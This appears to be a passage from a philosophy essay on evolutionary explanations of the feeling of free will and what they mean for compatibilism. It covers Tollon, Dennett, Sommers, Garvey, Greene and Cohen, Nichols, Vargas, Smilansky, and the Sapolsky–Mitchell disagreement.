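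Even if they are right that useful false beliefs are rare, this doesn't support the belief in undetermined choice. They accept that a properly working mind produces many false beliefs as side effects. A straight stick looks bent in water because the visual system doesn't correct for the way water bends light, though nothing is wrong with the viewer's eyes. If choices seem undetermined as a side effect of how people plan or learn, the presumption that useful beliefs are true doesn't apply, because it was the planning or learning that was useful.

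There is also no obvious way for people to discover and correct a mistaken belief that their choices are undetermined. The owner of the alarm clock finds out by looking at another clock, but being wrong about whether a choice was undetermined doesn't make anyone late. If deliberation didn't work, however, people's plans would regularly fail, and they would notice. So McKay and Dennett's presumption supports the belief that people control their actions, though they may have less control than they think.

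### Can a false belief in free will bring knowledge?

Tollon (2023), in *Free Will as An Epistemically Innocent False Belief*, assumes for the sake of argument that belief in free will is false, and argues that the belief might still help people learn. Tollon borrows the idea of epistemic innocence from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. A false belief is epistemically innocent if it significantly improves someone's knowledge or understanding, and no other belief available to them at the time would have done so.

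Bortolotti's example is BX, a musician who became quadriplegic in a car accident and whose partner left soon afterwards. BX came to believe that they were still together. The delusion may have made BX more willing to talk to doctors, and so to learn how to live after the accident.

Tollon thinks belief in free will could help people by giving them a coherent idea of why they act as they do, which makes them more confident about exploring the world. It could also encourage them to give reasons for their choices, which other people can then challenge. In one study Tollon describes, academics preferred male applicants for a laboratory job, although the applications differed only in the applicant's gender. The academics said the men were more competent. This wasn't the real reason, but having to state a reason makes it easier for someone else to expose the bias.

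People who feel in control tend to cope better, and Tollon expects them to be more willing to learn from others. In a 1977 study of people paralysed in accidents, those who blamed themselves coped better than those who blamed someone else or chance.

These benefits are plausible but indirect. The study of accidents doesn't show that feeling responsible caused people to cope better, and it didn't measure whether they learned more. People who invent reasons for what they did may just become more certain of those reasons. More importantly, the benefits seem to come from believing that your reasons and efforts matter, and you can believe this without believing in free will. A free will sceptic who prefers a male applicant can still give a reason and have a colleague challenge it.

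That also makes it hard to meet the condition that no other belief would help. Tollon admits that this is the weakest part of the argument, since many people don't believe in free will. Tollon answers that the condition applies to particular people, some of whom may find any alternative too implausible to believe. If so, the belief is innocent only for those people.

Glymour's explanation connects feeling free to gaining knowledge more directly than Tollon's. On Glymour's account, people learn from an action partly by assuming that it is unconfounded, whereas on Tollon's the belief makes them more likely to be in situations where they learn. The learning Glymour describes also doesn't depend on their opinion about free will, so a sceptic who shakes a tree learns as much as a believer.

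But Glymour's assumption is usually true, even if our choices are determined, and the learner doesn't need the further impression that those choices have no causes. So Glymour's example shows a true assumption that may come with a false impression, not a false belief that produces knowledge.

Tollon's argument is also compatible with the debunking argument. BX's delusion may have been helpful, but that gave BX no reason to think the relationship had survived. Similarly, if believing in undetermined choice helped people learn about the world, that would be a good excuse for the belief, but not evidence that their choices were undetermined.

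## What the evolutionary explanations mean for compatibilism

The debunking argument threatens the belief that choices are undetermined but not the belief that deliberation works. Compatibilists can welcome this, because they think free will requires only that deliberation works. But free will is also supposed to make people deserve praise or blame, and some philosophers accept that evolution gave people a lot of control but still deny that anyone deserves blame.

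### Dennett on avoiding harm

The best-known evolutionary defence of compatibilism is Daniel Dennett's *Freedom Evolves* (2003). Dennett tells a simplified story in which organisms gradually come to recognise reasons and make choices in a deterministic world. In a review of the book, Fischer (2003) describes a landmark in this story, when creatures become able to think about the future, notice threats to their plans and choose actions that will avoid them.

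A mussel closes its shell when a gull pecks at it, and a hare runs when it sees a fox. A farmer who finds fox tracks near the henhouse can mend the fence before the fox comes back. Even if determinism is true and the hens were always going to survive, the farmer still avoided losing them. The farmer's work saved them, just as the scoring step made Yudkowsky's planning program choose the bus.

When the book came out, Dennett told Publishers Weekly that an evolutionary perspective on free will is "your friend, not your foe". He has compared belief in a supernatural soul to the magic feather that Dumbo, the flying elephant, wrongly thinks he needs to fly. Dennett thinks people have the freedom they care about without such a soul, because they evolved to think beyond their immediate situation and they learn from experience and from each other.

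Dennett also uses evolution to explain how free choices could come from events that weren't free. Mammals evolved gradually from reptiles, and no animal was clearly the first. Someone could still argue that there can't be any mammals, because every mammal has a mammal for a mother and there have only ever been finitely many. That argument must be wrong, since mammals exist. Similarly, nothing that happened before you were born was up to you, but Dennett thinks that some of what happens now is.

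Vallicella fairly objects, in *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism*, that we can say which premise of the mammal argument is false, but the comparison doesn't tell us which premise of the Consequence Argument is false. The comparison works better against Galen Strawson's regress, the argument that you can't be responsible for a choice unless you were already responsible for what you were like. If responsibility comes in degrees, a child who is slightly responsible for sharing a toy could grow into someone who is more responsible for what they do. But small steps add up to responsibility only if some of them contribute a little, and a sceptic will say that none do, because every step is a matter of luck.

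Fischer, who thinks that people can be responsible even if determinism is true, objects instead to Dennett's dismissal of the ability to do otherwise with the past and the laws of nature held fixed. Dennett says that nobody who seriously investigates what is possible asks whether the same thing would happen again in exactly the same circumstances. Fischer answers that scientists ask broader questions partly because they don't know every detail of the past. When people decide what to do, they picture several paths leading from the past they actually have. A job in Lisbon gives you a reason to move only if you can get it from your actual situation, and it doesn't help that you could have got it if you had learned Portuguese as a child.

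Dennett could say that these paths are only part of how the chooser represents the options, like the bus and the bicycle in Yudkowsky's planning program. But then he has to explain, as Deery tries to do, why they seem to be more than that, and not just tell people that they shouldn't care.

### Sommers on control without deserved blame

The philosopher Tamler Sommers answered Dennett in "The Illusion of Freedom Evolves" (2007). According to Gjelsvik, in *Distributed Cognition and the Will*, Sommers claims that Dennett's story about the evolution of freedom works just as well as a story about the evolution of an illusion of freedom, and that the illusion isn't much of a problem.

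On the accountability explanation, such an illusion could spread because a reputation for punishing thieves protects your property whether or not thieves deserve to suffer.

Sommers (2005), in *Free Will Skepticism in Action*, distinguishes scepticism about free will from fatalism. Oedipus was going to kill his father and marry his mother whatever he did, and he did both while trying to avoid them. Free will sceptics don't think ordinary lives are like this, and they accept that "inside forces" such as character, decisions and discipline greatly affect what happens to people.

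Sommers gives the example of the basketball player Michael Jordan, who was lucky to be able to jump so high but wouldn't have been so good if he hadn't also practised obsessively. Sommers thinks that Jordan's discipline was real and made a difference, but that it was ultimately a matter of luck too. Jordan lacked what Sommers calls robust moral responsibility for having it, so he didn't ultimately deserve praise for it. Sommers would presumably say that the farmer's foresight saved the hens, but that the farmer doesn't ultimately deserve credit for being the sort of person who checks for tracks.

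So Dennett and Sommers agree about control but disagree about whether it is enough for deserved praise and blame. Even that disagreement is partial, because in *Reflections on Sam Harris’ “Free Will”* Dennett also rejects "Absolute Responsibility", the idea that wrongdoers are guilty in the eyes of God because their choices don't depend on outside causes. But he thinks people with the right kind of control are responsible in a sense that justifies our practice of holding each other to account.

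Part of the remaining disagreement is about words. The philosopher Bruce Waller believes in free will but not in moral responsibility. Syndicate's *The Stubborn System of Moral Responsibility* describes replies from philosophers who prefer to reserve the term "free will" for whatever could make people genuinely responsible. Waller and his critics could agree completely about what people can do and still disagree about whether to call those abilities free will.

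But we can also reasonably ask whether wrongdoers should suffer even when their suffering does no good. Sommers asks us to imagine that the Second World War is over, and that Hitler can either live on an island where he can't harm anyone or face trial at the cost of one more soldier's life. Sommers thinks that if you wouldn't sacrifice the soldier, you must agree that giving Hitler what he deserves adds very little to the case for fighting him. Refusing to sacrifice the soldier shows that deserved punishment isn't worth a life, but the punishment may still be worth something. Similarly, a shopkeeper is entitled to get a stolen bicycle back, even though we wouldn't sacrifice a soldier to return it.

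The debunking argument favours Sommers on this question. If anger at thieves spread because it deterred them, people would think that thieves deserve to suffer whether or not that was true. But the argument does little to undermine the view that deserving blame just means having knowingly broken a fair rule that you could have followed. People who never noticed who had broken the rules, or whether they had done it by accident, would have punished the wrong people and deterred nobody. An evolutionary explanation can therefore discredit the belief that suffering is good in itself for the guilty without discrediting every belief about who is to blame.

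### Garvey on self-control

Dennett and Sommers both assume that people have a good deal of control over what they do. The philosopher Brian Garvey argues that if the most prominent school of evolutionary psychology is right, people have less control than they think, even by compatibilist standards. He isn't arguing against compatibilism itself, but a compatibilist still has to show that people meet the conditions for free will.

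The school includes Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker. They think the mind consists mostly of modules, special-purpose mechanisms that work automatically and without access to much of the information held elsewhere in the mind. Their evidence includes people who lose the ability to recognise faces but otherwise see normally. Modules would also explain why two equal lines look unequal even after you have measured them. Donald Symons, another member, says that people are flexible about how they pursue their basic goals, but that the goals themselves are "both inflexible and specific".

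On this view, some desires arise automatically and go on motivating you after you have decided not to act on them. Garvey compares them to addictions and phobias. Most people think we should blame someone less for an act if an addiction made it very hard to resist. If evolved desires are similar, we should blame people less for acting on them too.

Evolutionary psychologists sometimes reply that people can override their desires. Garvey objects that these psychologists don't explain how the override works, or how it could exist in a mind made of modules. He concludes that their theory either undermines full responsibility or leaves out something important about motivation.

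The compatibilist's best reply is that a desire can persist without determining what you do. A carpenter who sees one of two equal planks as longer will still cut them according to the tape measure. In *Free Will as a Psychological Accomplishment*, Nahmias lists abilities that help people act against a persistent desire, such as shifting their attention, using willpower, building habits, and arranging their surroundings to avoid temptation. An inflexible desire may even be easier to plan around because it is predictable. For example, if you always want a cigarette after a drink, you can meet your friends for breakfast instead of at a bar.

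Garvey could say that people still find these desires hard to resist. Nahmias can accept this, because he thinks that free will comes in degrees and that people often have less of it than they believe. The question is then how hard each desire is to resist, which we can't learn just from the fact that it evolved. Hunger is among the oldest and most persistent desires, yet many people fast for religious reasons.

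The reply doesn't help the evolutionary psychologists, since imagining and weighing options seem to require the general-purpose thinking that they play down. But it gives compatibilists a good reason to doubt that the mind is as modular as the psychologists say. Baumeister avoids the problem because he thinks self-control evolved too.

### Should evolved anger make us punish?

In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, the psychologists Greene and Cohen (2004) distinguish retribution from the consequentialist justification for punishment, that it has good effects such as preventing crime. The law is officially compatibilist, since it requires only that defendants were rational enough to be responsible. But Greene and Cohen think retributivism gets its appeal from the libertarian idea that something beyond a person's genes, brain and upbringing makes their choices.

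Greene and Cohen give the example of Mr Puppet, who commits a murder during a drug deal. At the trial, a scientist testifies to having chosen all of Mr Puppet's genes and planned every important event in his life in order to make him a criminal. The method works 95% of the time. Mr Puppet was as rational as any other murderer, so the law should hold him fully responsible, but this seems unfair. Greene and Cohen argue that the scientist's intentions don't matter, and that forces beyond Mr Puppet's control produced his character, as they do everyone's.

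In his book *Bound*, Nichols draws on experiments by Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw to argue instead that people excuse victims of manipulation because somebody manipulated them. If he is right, the scientist does affect people's reactions, and their pity for Mr Puppet isn't evidence that they would excuse someone with an ordinary bad childhood. Incompatibilists could still argue that people *should* treat the two cases alike, but they would have to do so without relying on that pity.

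Greene and Cohen accept that people may never stop feeling that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. The impulse to punish may have been crucial to the evolution of cooperation, and it may still help keep societies stable. They compare this feeling to the way people see space. Physicists have discovered that space is curved, but we still see it as flat, which works well enough in a supermarket. Someone planning a spacecraft launch should use the more accurate theory. Similarly, we may be unable to give up retributive feelings in everyday life, but we should set them aside when we write criminal laws or decide whether to execute someone.

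When compatibilists such as Dennett ask what more anyone could want from free will, Greene and Cohen answer, "In a word: retributivism." They are willing to say that rational people who aren't under duress act freely, because the threat of punishment can influence them. But they don't think this kind of freedom makes anyone deserve to suffer.

They also predict that as neuroscience makes the causes of behaviour more vivid, people will lose interest in retribution. The experiments on punishment gave this only mixed support, and Nichols doubts it. According to May, he thinks that vivid accounts of a criminal's suffering reduce blame only for a while, by distracting people from their anger. For example, many readers pity the murderer Robert Harris because of his terrible childhood. Accepting determinism doesn't distract people in this way. Nichols also thinks that anger responds to injustice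 and motivates people to retaliate in a way that sadness about wrongdoing couldn't.

Nichols argues that the belief in retribution is hard to debunk as well as hard to lose. It is widespread, and people don't infer it from any other belief, including the belief that choices are undetermined. So we can't refute it by showing that choices are determined. The belief is based on anger, but a way of forming moral beliefs can be reliable even if it involves emotion.

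This is a good answer to the claim that retributivism depends on libertarianism, but a weaker answer to the evolutionary argument, because a belief that people don't infer from anything else can still come from an unreliable source. For example, a phobia can make someone believe that spiders are frightening without inferring it from anything else.

But Greene and Cohen have a similar problem. They want punishment to promote people's welfare, and natural selection presumably shaped our concern for welfare too. As Kahane warns, an evolutionary argument against one moral belief can easily be extended to others. Greene and Cohen therefore need to explain why the argument undermines retribution but not concern for welfare. They might say that everyone can tell from their own experience that suffering is bad, but nobody can tell in the same way that it is good when the guilty suffer. I think that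 reply is plausible, but it is an ethical argument rather than an evolutionary one.

### Revising the concept or keeping the illusion

If the ordinary idea of free will includes undetermined choice, and choices are in fact determined, it isn't obvious whether we should say that free will doesn't exist or that it isn't quite what people thought.

Nichols thinks that "free will exists" can be true or false, depending on the context. If sailors' stories about sea serpents came from seeing long, ribbon-like fish, we could say that sea serpents exist and are fish, or that there are only fish and no sea serpents. Nichols thinks "free will" works in a similar way. In some contexts, the term refers to something only if people have an undetermined ability to choose, and "free will exists" is false if they don't. In others, the term can refer to something people are partly wrong about, as they are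 about memory, and "free will exists" is true.

This could explain why the dispute is so hard to settle, but it leaves the practical questions open. Nichols thinks that blame and anger are justified whether or not we say free will exists, so in practice he sides with the compatibilists. To say in some contexts that free will doesn't exist, he also has to assume that choices are determined, which his debunking argument doesn't show.

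The philosopher Manuel Vargas thinks that we should revise the concept of free will. When people learned that whales weren't fish, they changed their idea of whales and didn't conclude that there weren't any. He thinks that the ordinary idea of free will has libertarian elements we should give up, but that we can keep praise and blame if we have a good justification for them. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), he argues that praise and blame help people become better at recognising and acting on moral considerations.

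Vargas's view differs from Greene and Cohen's because a practice can have a useful purpose without each decision within it depending on that purpose. Football has penalties because they make the game better, but a referee should award one because a player committed a foul, even if the game would be more exciting without it. In the same way, Vargas can say that someone deserves blame because of what they did, and justify the whole practice of blaming by its effects. This won't satisfy people who want desert to go deeper than the rules of a good practice, but Vargas would say that there is nothing deeper.

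Saul Smilansky proposes keeping the ordinary concept of free will, even though it includes an illusion. *Heading Off the Revolution*, an article on a website that promotes naturalism, reports that he advises academics not to publicise the truth, because people need the fiction of libertarian free will to stay psychologically healthy and to live together. Dennett thought that adults could cope with the truth, since they lose nothing worth wanting. But he also worried about sceptics telling the public that free will is an illusion. Why Evolution Is True's *The Atlantic denies the existence of free will* (2025) quotes his warning that this doctrine could have "profoundly unfortunate consequences if not rebutted forcefully".

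Sommers replies to Smilansky that a belief can be useful without being true. An American football player might tackle the opposing quarterback harder if he thought the quarterback was a child molester, but that wouldn't be a reason to believe it. Sommers also doubts that people need the illusion of free will. They get up in the morning to go to work, see their children or write a book, and none of these reasons depends on deserving praise. Smilansky himself has suggested that giving to charity is morally purer if you know you won't deserve credit for it.

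Smilansky's proposal depends on whether losing the belief in free will would do much harm, and experiments have found little sign that it does. The belief may also harm other people. *The Big Minority View*, a 2025 article on criminal justice, accepts that believing in free will is good for the believer, but asks whether it causes problems when people apply the belief to others. For example, thinking that anyone can overcome addiction with enough willpower might help you give up smoking, but it might also make you harsh towards a heroin addict.

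Giving up the illusion has its own risks. The sceptic Gregg Caruso proposes treating dangerous offenders somewhat as we treat carriers of an infectious disease, whom we may isolate although they have done nothing to deserve it. Why Evolution Is True's *Short take on a book* (2021) explains that Caruso doesn't think we may isolate offenders to deter others, since we don't isolate carriers for that reason. But the philosopher Farah Focquaert, a contributor to the Syndicate discussion, warns that a system that treats offenders as patients might mistreat and stigmatise them. One advantage of the idea that people deserve only so much punishment is that it limits how much we punish them.

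### Two biologists who disagree

Scientists who know the same biology also disagree about free will. In 2023, Robert Sapolsky argued in *Determined* that nobody has it, and Kevin Mitchell argued in *Free Agents* that evolution gave it to us. Rundquist's *Can Free Will Make Sense?* compares the two books.

Sapolsky traces a choice back through its causes, from what your neurons were doing a second earlier to your hormones that morning, your adolescence, your time in the womb, your genes, your ancestors' culture and the evolution of your species. No single science can explain the whole choice, but he thinks the sciences together leave no gap for free will. He challenges his opponents to find a neuron whose activity doesn't depend on its biological past.

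Mitchell starts from the idea that even an amoeba is an agent, because it acts for its own reasons. More complex animals build models of themselves and their surroundings. A hunting lion, for example, uses what it knows about gazelles, the terrain and its own hunger to decide when to attack. Humans can also think about their own reasons, set long-term goals and ask what they ought to do. Mitchell defines free will as this conscious, rational control. He adds that quantum events make the brain's activity slightly unpredictable, which leaves room for the whole person to influence what their neurons do.

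Rundquist finds Sapolsky more convincing, largely because Mitchell doesn't clearly explain how a person could use this room to control their neurons. Rundquist also cites a recent survey in which 61% of physicists favoured an indeterministic interpretation of quantum mechanics and 24% a deterministic one, though most weren't very confident.

Compatibilists can accept most of both books. They don't need Mitchell's quantum events, because the lion's model of the gazelles affects what the lion does whether or not its brain is deterministic. They also don't need to meet Sapolsky's challenge, because they don't think a free choice has to be independent of the past. His list of causes threatens their kind of free will only where a cause has damaged a person's ability to respond to reasons. Severe childhood trauma may do this, while growing up in a culture that taught you to keep promises probably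 doesn't. Mitchell and Sapolsky disagree mostly about what free will requires, and more biology is unlikely to settle that.

### Which explanations help compatibilism

No discovery about our ancestors could show by itself that free will is compatible with determinism. But most compatibilists also think people have free will, and the five evolutionary explanations bear on that second claim in different ways.

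The control explanation helps compatibilism the most. If Baumeister is right, natural selection favoured self-control and rational choice, which are close to what compatibilists mean by free will. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that evolution gives us good reason to expect a reliable connection between people's reasons and their decisions, and that deterministic mechanisms might provide it. If the feeling of freedom also tracks self-control, it is evidence of the freedom that compatibilists believe in. Incompatibilists can still say that this freedom isn't enough for deserved blame, and Sommers would agree.

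The learning explanation helps compatibilists a little. In *We believe in freedom of the will so that we can learn*, Glymour ties the feeling of freedom to an assumption that is usually true in a deterministic world, so compatibilists can use the explanation to account for libertarian intuitions without accepting them. But the explanation isn't evidence that people have free will, because an animal that learns what shaking a tree does by shaking trees at random may still be unable to respond to any reason for leaving a tree alone.

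Voland's explanation, that people first attributed a will to others in order to predict them, is neutral on compatibilism. We can predict a dog's behaviour by thinking about what it wants, but that doesn't show that the dog is responsible for biting someone. Voland also assumes that mental states never affect behaviour. This would undermine compatibilism, because people can't respond to reasons if their thoughts make no difference to what they do. But his explanation doesn't depend on that assumption.

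Wilson's explanation weakens the case of compatibilists who treat the feeling of freedom as evidence of control. If people feel free because the alternative is despair, they would probably feel free even when they had little control, and they may have less than they think. Garvey reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Wilson's explanation doesn't show that people have no control, since they could overestimate their control and still have some.

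The accountability explanation could help or hurt compatibilism. Compatibilists often point out that ordinary people hold wrongdoers responsible even in stories where everything is determined, as most people did with the man who burned down his house to kill his family. If people call wrongdoers free because they want to punish them, these judgements are poor evidence that determined people can be responsible. If anger affects judgements in this way, incompatibilists also lose some evidence, but probably less, since their favourite examples tend to make people less angry. However, people don't see freedom only where they want to punish. The Science Trends article reports that those who more strongly wanted to reward a good action also thought it was freer.

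The evolutionary explanation is more helpful to compatibilists if judgements of responsibility evolved to pick out people who can respond to blame. Gibson (2026) argues that, from the start, these judgements took account of whether someone broke a rule intentionally. The ability to recognise intentions is older than morality, and it would have helped people choose good partners, since someone who steps on your foot by accident is a safer partner than someone who does it on purpose. If Gibson is right, blame has always depended partly on the kind of control that compatibilists care about. This supports compatibilists such as Vargas, who justify blame by what it does for people. It doesn't support the view that the guilty should suffer even when it helps nobody, because choosing a good partner only requires knowing who means you harm.
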